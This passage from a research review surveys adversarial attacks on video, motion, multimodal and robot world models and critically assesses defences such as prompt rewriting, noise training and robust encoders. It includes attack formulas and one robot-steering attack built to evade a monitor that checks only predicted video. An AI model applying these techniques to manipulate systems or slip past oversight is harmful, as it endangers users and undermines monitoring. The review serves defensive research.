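Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the language model GPT-2, and by this measure ALERT-Motion's prompts are by far the most natural. Its lead in reaching the target is less certain. It did best on MDM (the table shows the version with 1,000 denoising steps), but on MLD it had the fewest top-three results. With 20 cases, a gap of two or three could easily be chance. Miao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with TMR to show that their result doesn't depend on the evaluator, but TMR also guided the search, so this isn't an independent check.

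The feedback from generated movements seems to matter. When a random update replaced step 4, the true description reached the top three on MLD only 4 times, about what guessing would achieve.

A fluent prompt can also reveal the target. For a jump with raised hands, the search found a sentence about someone eager to "bounce and bound with an abundance of energy". Readers would expect jumping, much as "pepperoni" suggests pizza, so a video of a jump matches the prompt. The sentence encoder gives a low similarity because the wording differs, even though the meaning is close.

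### Changing a picture to change a written answer

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, a CLIP vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network converts them to the format of word vectors, and the language model processes them together with the question. An attacker can change the language model's input by altering the picture's pixels, without changing the question.

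Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use the model's ordinary training loss for this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\sum_{t}\log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x+\delta,\,p\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\delta$ the perturbation, $p$ the question, and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ in the sentence $y$. The attacker can try to make the answer wrong by setting $y$ to the correct answer and raising the loss, or to force a particular answer by setting $y$ to that answer and lowering the loss.

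The attacks targeted LLaVA with several vision encoders, using 500 pictures from the COCO dataset. CIDEr scores measure how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, and higher scores are better.

| Vision encoder | Original pictures | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE, a CLIP fine-tuned on attacked pictures | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
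| AdvXLCLIP-H, pretrained on attacked pictures and their captions | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

With the standard encoder, changing each colour value by at most 4/255 reduced the score by 89% in 100 gradient steps. The stronger attack uses several correct captions for each picture and tries again on pictures where the first attempt failed. The difference between the rows suggests that much of the weakness is in the vision encoder, though AdvXLCLIP-H is also larger than the other two networks.

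Targeted attacks worked too. Malik and colleagues tried to force three captions on each of 25 pictures, and they succeeded nearly every time with the standard encoder. Each of these attacks took 10,000 steps.

### Why the text loss makes the search easier

The attacker can compute this loss without generating an answer. The formula supplies the earlier words $y_{<t}$, so one forward pass through the network gives the probability of every word in the sentence, and a backward pass shows how to adjust every pixel value. LLaVA's encoder takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, which have 338,688 color values. A query to a black-box video model takes far longer and returns one number.

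The attacker can also see progress in the loss before the answer changes. If the attacker wants the word "panda" and its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the model will probably still write something else, but that word's contribution to the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so the attacker knows the change helped. The loss is also the same every time for a given picture and sentence, whereas a video's score varies with its starting noise, so a lower score after a word is changed may be due to chance.

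These advantages depend on having the model's weights. Someone attacking a multimodal language model through an online service has no gradient either. An attacker with a video model's weights could compute a gradient, but would have to backpropagate through every denoising step, and for a prompt the gradient would still point to an embedding between those of actual words. The methods for protecting photographs avoid both problems by changing pixels and using only a few denoising steps.

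### Spoiling a world model's predictions

A video world model predicts how a scene will look as someone acts in it. It starts from one image, takes camera movements or game actions as they arrive, and generates the video in chunks, each conditioned on the previous ones. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) perturb the starting image. They have no correct future video to compare with and don't know which movements the user will choose. They also say that taking a gradient through the whole generated sequence is computationally prohibitive.

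BadWorld therefore attacks the start of denoising. In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity $v=\epsilon-z$, where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise and $z$ the finished latent, and the sampler subtracts it bit by bit. If every prediction were half its proper size, the sampler would stop at $\epsilon-\tfrac12 v=\tfrac12(\epsilon+z)$, halfway between noise and video. Shen and colleagues tested this by shrinking the velocities directly, and the videos came out grey, blurred and disordered. The attack gets a similar effect from the image:

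$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.05}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(\epsilon,\,t,\,x+\delta,\,\tau)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the starting image, $\tau$ is a sequence of camera movements or actions, and $t$ is a step from the earliest 5% of denoising. The latent is still nearly pure noise at that stage, so the attacker can feed in random noise instead of a video. The search takes 300 gradient steps, with a new random $\tau$ at each step, and the perturbation budget is about 13/255. A more elaborate version searches for the camera paths on which the perturbation works worst and optimises the perturbation on those paths.

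On Astra, a camera-controlled model built on Wan 2.1, the attack lowered an image-quality score from 0.690 to 0.513 over 100 images. Random noise of similar strength lowered it only to 0.680. An error score for scene geometry rose from 0.151 to 0.264 under the attack, and searching for difficult camera paths instead of using random ones raised it only to 0.265.

The small-velocity loss lowered image quality on Matrix-Game 2.0, a model controlled by discrete game actions, from 0.648 to 0.442. A loss that pushes the velocity away from that of a still video lowered it further, to 0.364. The small-velocity loss therefore wasn't the strongest by every measure on this model, although Shen and colleagues describe it as consistently the strongest.

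The opposite loss, which pulls the velocity toward a still video, made Matrix-Game's output nearly static, with an image quality score of 0.623. This attack resembles T2VAttack's attempt to freeze ModelScope's scenes, except that here the attacker changes an image and can follow a gradient.

When the attack sampled steps from the whole denoising process, its effect almost disappeared. Shen and colleagues conclude that the early steps matter most because they set the scene's structure. But the attack could also have failed because of unrealistic inputs, if it used pure noise at later steps, when the model would normally receive a partly denoised video.

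The perturbation is also fragile. In a test on ten images, JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the geometry error from 0.266 to 0.164, close to its value without an attack.

### Changing a map or a path

Some world models take structured inputs that an attacker can alter instead of the image. DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, for example, generate driving scenes from road maps and from 3D boxes that mark where vehicles are. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attack these inputs with a method called PhysCond-WMA. They aim to produce a video that looks normal but shows the wrong events, such as a traffic light of the wrong colour or a car that vanishes.

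The attack has two stages. The first makes small changes while keeping the denoising close to an ordinary run. Once the difference falls below a threshold, the second stage pushes the video toward a target image, such as one with an extra vehicle, and averages this push over successive steps to keep the frames consistent.

The description centres on small changes to the map and box features, but the equations also add gradients to the network's noise prediction at each step. This interferes directly with the generation and requires much deeper access than corrupting a map file.

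The targeted attack on DriveDreamer2 succeeded in 55% of 100 videos according to human raters and 30% according to GPT-5. Raters judged whether objects were recognisable, events were physically coherent and the driving was sensible, and an average degradation above 0.5 counted as success. Neither figure therefore measures how often the target appeared. The paper gives no corresponding rate for videos without an attack, so some of the 55% may be ordinary generation errors. Attacking only the map succeeded in 40% of videos and attacking only the boxes in 39%, so the channels' effects seem to add to each other.

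Guo and colleagues also used videos from DriveDreamer to train a detector of objects on the road. Without synthetic videos, its average precision was 30.2. Adding normal synthetic videos raised this to 30.9, whereas adding attacked ones instead lowered it to 29.8.

In *CtrlAttack*, the altered input is a path. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlAttack*, study I2V models that let a user specify where an object should move, as a box in each frame. Independent changes to each box would make the motion jerky, so the attack chooses a small velocity $v_s$ for every frame and adds them up:

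$$\tilde b_t=b_t+\sum_{s\le t}v_s$$

Here $b_t$ is the requested position of the box in frame $t$ and $\tilde b_t$ is the altered position. A velocity of one pixel per frame to the right would put the box 16 pixels too far right by frame 16. A few smooth cosine curves describe all the velocities, so there are only a handful of numbers to search over.

In the black-box version, the attacker generates videos with slightly different numbers, tracks the object with software and changes the numbers in the direction that causes the largest deviation. The attacker has no gradient, but because the inputs are continuous, the result for one path helps predict the results for nearby paths, which isn't true of neighbouring words in a dictionary. The white-box version instead shifts the positions at which the model samples its internal features.

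Success rates on four models were 90–94% for the white-box attack and 81–89% for the black-box attack. However, the criterion was weak, because any increase in the distance between the object's path and the requested one counted as success. The average distance rose by 19–32% in the white-box attack and by only 9–13% in the black-box attack. Changing only the starting noise would produce a success in about half of the videos. Versions without the smooth structure succeeded in only 15–35% of cases, so the full method probably has a real effect.

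Even a real deviation from the original path may not mean the controls failed. If the attacker moves the path slightly to the right and the object follows it, the controls have worked as intended, but the test still counts the attack as successful. The same ambiguity arises when a video follows an altered prompt. Comparing the object's motion with both the original and altered paths would help show whether the controls failed or correctly followed the altered input.

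Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that two measures of visual quality changed little, FID by at most 6 and FVD by at most 130, but in their results FID rose by 12 on one model and FVD fell by 454 on another. The fall in FVD shows that the attack altered more than the object's path, although it isn't damage, because a lower FVD means the videos were closer to real ones.

### Steering a robot with one fixed pattern

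World action models control robots by using one network to predict both the next video frames and the robot's next movements from camera images and a written instruction. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one pattern per model that pushes the robot's arm in a chosen direction. The attacker adds this pattern to every frame from every camera in every task, changing no colour value by more than 4/255, and leaves the instruction unchanged.

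The pattern minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\alpha_h(x+\delta,\,L)-a^{*}\big)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the camera image, $L$ the instruction, $\alpha_h$ one coordinate of the arm's movement at step $h$, $H$ the number of steps predicted at once, and $a^{*}$ the target. Dai and colleagues set $a^{*}$ to the largest value in the training data. They pass the gradient back through every denoising step, which Shen and colleagues considered impractical for long world-model videos. The attacker pays this cost once per model and needs no further search while the robot is running.

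On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, three models completed 94–100% of tasks without the pattern and none with it. The success rate of a fourth, LingBot-VA, dropped to 2–11%. On another benchmark, RoboTwin, the success rates of six models fell from 87–94% to 0–2%. With random noise of the same strength, success rates were at least 52% on LIBERO and 85% on RoboTwin.

A robot can fail in many ways, so these figures alone don't show that the attacker controlled it. To test for control, Dai and colleagues measured how far the chosen coordinate moved toward the target, as a percentage of half the coordinate's range. The shift was 56–91% for the first three models on LIBERO, 18–20% for LingBot-VA and 30–85% on RoboTwin. Noise and an earlier untargeted attack, BadWAM, moved the coordinate by at most 1.6%.

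This is stronger evidence of targeted control than any test on text-to-video prompts has produced, but the attacker controls only one number. The main experiments target only its extreme value. They don't show that an attacker could set a moderate value or make the robot carry out a different task.

#### Tracing the route through the model

To find out how the pattern affects the arm, Dai and colleagues ran each model with and without the pattern, using the same starting noise. They then replaced some of the internal values in the attacked run with those from the clean run. If the shift toward the target is $T$ before the replacement and $T'$ afterwards, the replaced values account for a share $R=1-T'/T$ of the effect.

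The pattern can affect the movement through the current camera frame or through the predicted frames. In the five models whose action network reads the predicted frames, restoring those frames removed 61–94% of the effect. In FastWAM-Joint, restoring the predicted frames removed 64% and restoring the current frame removed 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the two routes interact.

Some researchers have proposed checking the predicted video before the robot acts. Dai and colleagues therefore made a second pattern with a penalty for changing the prediction. In three of the five models, this pattern worked mainly through the current frame instead of the predicted frames. Restoring the current frame removed 87–99% of the effect, while restoring the predicted frames removed only 9–15%. In the other two models, the attack still worked mainly through the predicted frames.

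The researchers then executed the movements that FastWAM-Joint chose for 200 starting positions. On average, the arm ended up 13.3 cm from its normal position. In 93% of cases, the predicted video looked more like the undisturbed movement than like what the robot actually did, so a monitor that inspected only the prediction could miss the change. The attack was less well hidden on RoboTwin, where the predictions still differed from the clean ones more than they did under random noise.

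The tracing also suggests that the size of an internal change does not reliably predict its effect. Dai and colleagues split the change in the video network's internal vectors into perpendicular directions and ranked them by energy, the average squared size of the change along each. The top direction accounted for 41–66% of the energy, but keeping only that direction reproduced at most 7% of the shift in the arm's movement. Directions 2 to 16 accounted for only 11–18% of the energy, yet removing them cancelled 96–99% of the effect in seven of the eight models. Removing 15 random directions cancelled 9–39%.

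A similar sensitivity to a few directions could explain why large changes to ModelScope's prompt embedding did little damage to its videos. One could test this by splitting the change into directions in the same way, removing one group at a time and checking whether the panda reappears in the video.

#### Getting the pattern in front of the camera

SteerTrace's attacker has to alter the camera images digitally. A printed pattern stuck on an object requires less access, but its apparent shape and size change as the camera moves. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) optimised a printable texture for many viewpoints. In kitchen videos not used for the optimisation, rendering the texture onto objects caused three models that predict a person's next action to get an average of 41% of their previously correct answers wrong, compared with 4% for a plain black patch. The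 three models output action labels, so the result doesn't show whether a printed texture could steer a robot or a generated video.

### The attacks side by side

A black-box attack on a video prompt is most similar to ALERT-Motion in how it searches and to the black-box version of CtrlAttack in the resources it needs. The table lists each study's criterion for success but omits the success rates, because a worse caption, a failed robot task and a panda missing from the output can't be measured on the same scale.

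| Attack | What the attacker changes | Words or continuous values | What the attacker must observe | What counts as success | What one trial costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2VAttack, on text-to-video models | Up to three words, or one added word | Words | Finished videos | Poorer match with the original prompt, or less motion | One complete video |
| Query-free attack on Stable Diffusion | Five added characters | Characters | The text encoder's vectors, plus gradients in one version | Poorer match between image and prompt | One pass through the text encoder |
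| Anti-Prompt, on image-to-video models | Pixels of the starting photo | Continuous | Weights and gradients | Lower video quality | A denoising step with its gradient |
| ALERT-Motion, by Miao and colleagues | The whole prompt | Words | Finished movements | Movement matches the target's description | One complete movement |
| Pixel attack on LLaVA, by Malik and colleagues | Pixels | Continuous | Weights and gradients | Worse answer, or a chosen one | One forward and one backward pass |
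| BadWorld, by Shen and colleagues | Pixels of the starting image | Continuous | Weights and gradients | Lower video quality and consistency | One early denoising prediction with its gradient |
| PhysCond-WMA, by Guo and colleagues | Map and box features, and the denoising itself | Continuous | Weights and gradients | Average degradation rating above 0.5 | One 25-step generation with gradients |
| CtrlAttack, black-box version, by Xu and colleagues | Path of an object | Continuous | Finished videos | Object strays further from the requested path | One complete video |
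| SteerTrace, by Dai and colleagues | One pattern on all camera frames | Continuous | Weights, gradients and training frames | Task fails and one coordinate moves toward the target | One full prediction with gradients through every denoising step |

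## Which defences work?

No defence of the text path seems to have passed a proper test against a word-level attack on a video model. The best evidence is for a CLIP text encoder retrained on misspelled captions, but its developers tried it only in image generators. CAT-Video, a training method that adds noise to prompt embeddings, works inside a video generator, but its noise is random rather than chosen by an attacker. Li and colleagues credit prompt rewriting with protecting HunyuanVideo, but they didn't measure its effect separately. Spelling correction, detection of odd words and mathematical guarantees have only been proposed for video prompts.

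### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting was designed to turn the short requests users tend to type into the long descriptions that newer video models work best with, not to defend against attacks. A language model expands the request, and the text encoder reads only the expanded version. For example, "A cyclist racing through a bustling city" might become a paragraph about the rider's jacket, the wet road and the camera angle.

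If an attacker puts "diffuser" in front of that prompt, the rewriter might drop the word as a mistake, which would defeat the attack. It might instead add the word to the scene, perhaps as a scent diffuser in a shop window, and the longer description could then give the object more weight than the single word had. A rewriter can probably undo some synonym substitutions, such as turning "a moo-cow lam to conjoin a herd of its kind" back into a cow running to its herd. But if the prompt asks for an "ailurus" in a kitchen, the rewriter should describe a red panda, because nothing in the text shows that the user originally typed "panda".

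HunyuanVideo rewrites prompts, but inserting one word still lowered its semantic score by 21.4 points and its temporal score by 29.9. Li and colleagues' claim that the rewriting "effectively neutralizes" the insertion attack is therefore too strong. CogVideoX's semantic score fell only 3.3 points more. CogVideoX also has an optional rewriting step, but Li and colleagues credit only HunyuanVideo's.

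These experiments may not have used a prompt rewriter. The one that Li and colleagues cite, Hunyuan-Large, is a language model with 52 billion active parameters. At one byte each, those parameters alone would need 52 GB of memory, but the two graphics cards that ran HunyuanVideo have 48 GB in total. The researchers could have rewritten the prompts on other hardware or with a smaller model, but their list of settings doesn't include a rewriter.

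Even if it did run, comparing HunyuanVideo with other models can't isolate its effect. HunyuanVideo has 13 billion parameters, compared with about 2 billion for the tested versions of ModelScope and CogVideoX, and it uses a different text encoder and different training videos. Any of these differences could explain a gap of a few points.

An on-off test would use one model, the same prompts and the same seeds, and change only the rewriter. If $C$ is the average score for clean prompts and $A$ the average for attacked ones, the benefit of rewriting is

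$$B=(C_{\text{off}}-A_{\text{off}})-(C_{\text{on}}-A_{\text{on}})$$

Suppose an attack lowers the score from 80 to 55 without prompt rewriting and from 83 to 70 with it. Rewriting then reduces the loss from 25 points to 13, a benefit of 12 points. Comparing only the attacked scores, 55 and 70, would give 15 points because it includes the 3 points that rewriting adds to clean prompts. Testing clean and attacked prompts, each with and without rewriting, requires 4,200 videos for 105 prompts and ten seeds.

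We don't know how well prompt rewriting protects people who use video models today. Anyone running HunyuanVideo or CogVideoX can skip it. T2VAttack doesn't cover any commercial services. A company could also change its rewriter without changing the video model, so a result for one version of a service might not hold for the next.

### Correcting spelling and flagging odd words

T2VAttack's misspelled insertions are meant to get past human readers. Someone who sees "poemlol a cat eating food out of a bowl" may take the first word for a typing error and may not realise that it was "pomelo", a citrus fruit. But a spelling checker looks up every word in a list, so it will find "poemlol" and can then search for listed words that are a few edits away. "Pomelo" is two edits away. Another of the study's misspellings, "peraf9raie", is three edits from "perforate", and at that distance more wrong candidates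 also match.

However, correcting the word may make things worse, because correctly spelled insertions did more damage on all four models. A program that silently changes "poemlol" to "pomelo" could give the model a more harmful prompt. Asking the user whether the word belongs there would be safer.

Spelling correction can't help with the main insertion attack because its words are all spelled correctly. It would also miss the study's least noticeable attack, which changes "drinking" to "drink". A grammar checker might catch that one, since "a panda drink coffee" is missing a verb ending, and restoring "drinking" would undo the attack. Li and colleagues test neither kind of checker and leave countermeasures to future work.

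To catch correctly spelled words that don't belong, software could use a language model to measure how much more probable the prompt becomes without each word:

$$\Delta_i=\log P(X_{-i})-\log P(X)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the language model assigns to a text, and $X_{-i}$ is the prompt with word $i$ deleted. Deleting "bouillabaisse" from "bouillabaisse a squirrel eating a burger" leaves an ordinary phrase, so $\Delta_i$ is large and the program can flag the word.

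People often ask video models for improbable things, so a detector may flag legitimate prompts such as "Two pandas discussing an academic paper". Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked prompts and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, and that one prompt in 1,000 is attacked. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would catch 90 attacks and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. These rates are invented, but any detector would have the same problem if attacks are rare.

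An attacker can also run the detector on candidate words before generating any videos and keep only the ones that pass. This might not make the attack much less effective, since the mostly common words from GPT-2's vocabulary did about four-fifths as much damage to ModelScope as the default list. But this is weak evidence, because a common word can still look out of place.

### Training a video model on noisy embeddings

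Another approach is to make the video model less sensitive to changes in the prompt embedding. In *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation*, Maduabuchi, Chen and colleagues (2025) add random noise to each caption's embedding during training but keep the original video as the target. The denoiser should then learn to produce similar videos from similar embeddings. The method is called CAT-LVDM in the paper and CAT-Video in its ICLR 2026 listing.

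They propose two ways of generating the noise. Batch-Centered Noise Injection (BCNI) uses

$$n_{\text{BCNI}}=\rho\,\lVert z-\bar z\rVert_2\,(2u-1)$$

where $z$ is the caption's embedding, $\bar z$ the average embedding in the current training batch, $u$ a random number between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ the noise level, from 0.025 to 0.2. At $\rho=0.075$, an embedding 10 units from the average gets noise between −0.75 and 0.75, while one that is 2 units away gets at most 0.15 in either direction. Unusual captions therefore get more noise. The paper says that the noise follows the embedding's deviation from the average, but the formula uses only the length of that deviation, and the appendix calls the noise "direction-agnostic". BCNI therefore adapts the amount of noise but not its direction.

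Spectrum-Aware Contextual Noise (SACN) arranges the embedding as a matrix and splits it into components with a singular value decomposition, $z=U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V^{\top}$, where $s_j$ is the size of component $j$. The noise is

$$n_{\text{SACN}}=\rho\,U\,\mathrm{diag}(\xi\odot\sqrt{s})\,V^{\top},\qquad \xi_j\sim\mathcal N(0,e^{-j/D})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $D$ is the matrix's dimension. Because of the square root, a component of size 100 gets about five times as much noise as one of size 4. Maduabuchi and colleagues associate the large components with smooth overall motion, such as a car's path, and the small ones with detail. It isn't obvious that components of a text embedding divide up this way.

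### What the FVD results measure

The main measure is Fréchet video distance (FVD). A pretrained network turns each video into a vector, and the metric compares the vectors of real videos ($r$) with those of generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FVD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector of each set and $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors vary. A lower FVD is better. FVD is a poor test of whether a model follows its prompt because it compares whole collections of videos. Shuffling the videos among the prompts would not change the score.

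Maduabuchi and colleagues trained 73 versions of DEMO, a 2.3-billion-parameter model, on about two million captioned clips and evaluated them on four datasets. The table compares their two methods with two simpler kinds of noise, Gaussian and uniform, which ignore the structure of the embeddings. It gives the best FVD across six noise levels, with the average, calculated for this report, in brackets.

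| Noise during training | WebVid-2M | MSR-VTT | MSVD | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 543 | 602 | 502 |
| BCNI | 360 (449) | 396 (479) | 374 (508) | 506 (657) |
| SACN | 438 (476) | 440 (484) | 511 (551) | 440 (476) |
| Gaussian | 400 (465) | 445 (534) | 453 (545) | 615 (658) |
| Uniform | 443 (494) | 527 (570) | 551 (603) | 600 (648) |

The paper's main claim is that BCNI reduces FVD by 31.9% on the first three datasets, but that figure uses the best noise level for each dataset. Averaged over all six levels, the reduction is about 14%. Results also vary erratically between levels. On MSR-VTT, BCNI scored 414 at 10% noise, 515 at 15% and 396 at 20%, so a developer couldn't easily predict which setting would work. On UCF-101, BCNI did worse at every noise level than training without noise.

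SACN's claimed 12.3% improvement on UCF-101 may also come from a copying error. At two of the six noise levels, SACN's scores on UCF-101 and MSR-VTT are identical to two decimal places (440.28 and 446.78), so one column probably contains numbers copied from the other. The 12.3% depends on the 440.28 score. Without the two duplicated scores, the best improvement on UCF-101 would be 9.2%.

These results don't seem to measure how much an altered prompt damages a video. The paper reports 292 evaluations, which is exactly 73 models times four datasets, so there are no separate runs comparing clean and altered test prompts on the same model. The table shows that some noise during training can make videos more realistic, which is useful but different from resisting an attack.

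One comparison in the paper, labelled "adversarial noise", lists an FVD of 445.3 against 360.3 for CAT-Video. But 445.3 is also the best score for Gaussian noise on MSR-VTT, and 360.3 is BCNI's best score on WebVid-2M. The paper therefore seems to compare random noise on one dataset with BCNI on another, with no attacker choosing the noise.

Maduabuchi and colleagues also trained 30 of the models on captions with words swapped, replaced, added, removed or altered, and report that these models had worse FVD than those trained with BCNI and SACN. But these caption changes are the closest match to T2VAttack's edits. The insertion attack would be worth running on the models trained with added words, because they might resist it better even though their ordinary videos are less realistic.

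### Why random noise is an easier test

A model can tolerate random noise and still fail when someone chooses the change. Suppose an embedding has 768 numbers, the size in CAT-Video's experiments, and the denoiser reacts strongly to movement in only one direction. Random noise of length $r$ spreads over all 768 directions, so its typical movement in the sensitive one is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{768}}\approx\frac{r}{28}$$

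An attacker who could choose the direction freely would put the whole length $r$ there, 28 times as much. Training on random noise would almost never show the model that case. A prompt attacker can only make changes that come from actual words, so the real gap is probably smaller.

CAT-Video's theory doesn't close this gap. It bounds the average squared change in the denoiser's prediction by $L^2\rho^2d$, where $L$ is a limit on the network's sensitivity and $d$ is the number of directions the noise covers. The bound is smaller than for ordinary noise because the noise covers fewer directions, not because the model has become less sensitive. An attacker isn't restricted to those directions.

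Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation*, disturb frames that a model has already generated rather than its text conditioning. They find that a deliberately chosen disturbance changes later frames far more than Gaussian noise does.

### Retraining the text encoder

An adversarially trained encoder learns from the most damaging changes that a search can find. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, did this for CLIP's text encoder with a method called LEAF:

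$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{S_i'}\ \big\lVert\phi(S_i)-\phi_\theta(S_i')\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the original encoder, $\phi_\theta$ is the copy being trained, $S_i$ is a caption, and $S_i'$ is the same caption with one character changed. The copy learns to give $S_i'$ the vector that the original encoder gave $S_i$. Because the targets are the original encoder's vectors, an image generator can use the new encoder without being retrained.

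To find a damaging change, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions in the caption and keeps the position that moves the vector furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the vector furthest. This takes about 3 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an older attack called Charmer. LEAF rejects changes that create a new English word, because an encoder's output should change when "cat" becomes "car".

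The table shows how accurately CLIP sorts news articles into topics, before and after Charmer changes one character.

| CLIP size | Text encoder | Normal text | One character changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Original | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LEAF | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Original | 71.1% | 37.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | LEAF | 71.1% | 50.2% |

LEAF recovers roughly half of the lost accuracy on the smaller model and somewhat less on the larger one, and it barely reduces performance on normal text. Charmer is a more thorough search than the one used in training, which makes the result more convincing.

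Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared training on random character changes with training on the worst changes found by the search. In a version of the smaller model that already had a robust image encoder, training on random changes raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half the 18.7-point gain from training on the worst changes.

The LEAF encoders were also tested in two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, against an attack that moves the text vector as far as possible, much like that of Zhuang and colleagues. On SDXL, the images matched the original captions better with LEAF than with the standard encoders. In a demonstration with two characters changed in each of five captions, the original SDXL produced completely different images for two captions, while all five images remained recognisable with LEAF.

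Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test LEAF on a video generator, and it may help less there because attacks that only move the text vector have so far done little to video models. The one that Li and colleagues adapted from Zhuang and colleagues lowered the semantic score by at most 3.3 points and the temporal score by at most 6.7. Charmer might do more damage, but Li and colleagues didn't test it. They also left out word-level changes, because these often alter a sentence's meaning.

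LEAF's objective may even help an attacker who inserts words. "Microwave a dog running happily" contains no spelling mistakes, so the new encoder should give it nearly the same vector as the old one did. If the attacker writes "microwava" instead, the new encoder should move the vector toward the one for "microwave", the more damaging prompt. A spelling corrector has the same weakness.

It could still help against typing errors in the user's own words. This would be easiest to check on ModelScope, because its CLIP encoder is the same size as the larger one in the table, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues have published their encoders. CogVideoX and Open-Sora would need a version for T5.

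### Guarantees against word changes

Certified robustness means proving, rather than testing, that no change to the input within a stated limit can do more than a stated amount of damage. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list. Li and colleagues cite Text-CRS, a 2024 certified robustness framework for text, but don't apply it to video.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published method for video. Suppose a system randomly keeps $k$ of the $n$ words in a prompt, generates a video from them, and repeats this many times. If an attacker inserts one word, a random selection includes it with probability $k/(n+1)$. All the other selections contain only the user's words and are as likely relative to each other as before. With scores between 0 and 100, the average score can therefore fall by at most

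$$100\cdot\frac{k}{n+1}$$

This holds for any inserted word, even if the attacker tries the whole dictionary. For a nine-word prompt, keeping three words limits the loss to 30 points, which is about the same as the largest average loss of semantic score from T2VAttack's insertion attack (30.1 points). That attack lowered the temporal score by up to 62.9 points, so the limit would help more with motion than with content, but three random words often won't include the action. Keeping one word would lower the limit to 10 points, but the video would then be generated from a single word such as "coffee" or "in".

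Random deletion suits classifiers better than video models. A few words from a news article often reveal its topic, and the system can take a vote among the predicted labels. A video model has no way to take a vote among 100 different videos, and the guarantee covers their average score, not the one video that the user receives. A useful certificate for video would have to keep most of the prompt while still limiting the damage from an attack, which random deletion can't do.

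### The test a defence has to pass

A defence should face an attacker who knows how it works and searches for changes that get past it. If $R$ is whatever the defence does to the prompt and $G$ is the defended video model, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_{X'}\ f\big(G(R(X'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(X,X')\ge\kappa$$

Testing a defence with words found by attacking the undefended model shows only whether those words still work, not whether an attacker could find new ones. If the defence uses a language model to rewrite prompts, an attacker could first run 1,000 candidate words through it, discard the ones it drops, and generate videos only for the rest. The extra language-model calls should take little compute compared with generating the videos. The same filtering works against a spelling checker or an odd-word detector. For a retrained encoder or a model trained on noise,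 the attacker would run the whole search on the defended model.

After the search, the researchers should retest the winning prompts with new seeds and, if the rewriter's output varies, with new rewrites. Otherwise a random rewriter could look worse than it is. On ModelScope, the losses fitted a model in which scores vary by 6.4 points from video to video, and picking the worst of 64 accounted for about 24 points. If random rewriting raised that variation to 8 points, picking the worst of 64 would produce a loss of about 30 points, even if rewriting did no harm on average. Zhu and colleagues' results on equivalent wordings suggest that the variation from rewording can be large.

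Researchers must also test defences on ordinary prompts, because a model that ignored its input and always produced the same video would resist every attack. They should report how many ordinary prompts a detector flags and how often a rewriter removes something the user wanted. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report such side effects. With their smaller encoder, for instance, accuracy at classifying ordinary images fell from 76.4% to 73.4%.

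| Defence | Tried in a video generator? | Did an attacker search against the defended system? | Is the cost on ordinary inputs known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Yes, according to Li and colleagues | Only if the rewriter was on | No on-off comparison |
| Spelling correction and odd-word detection | No known test | No known test | No |
| CAT-Video | Yes | No clear evidence | Partly, through FVD |
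| LEAF encoder | No, only in image generators | Yes, with changed characters | Yes, for classification and image search |
| Certified robustness | No known test | Not needed if the proof holds | Not for video |
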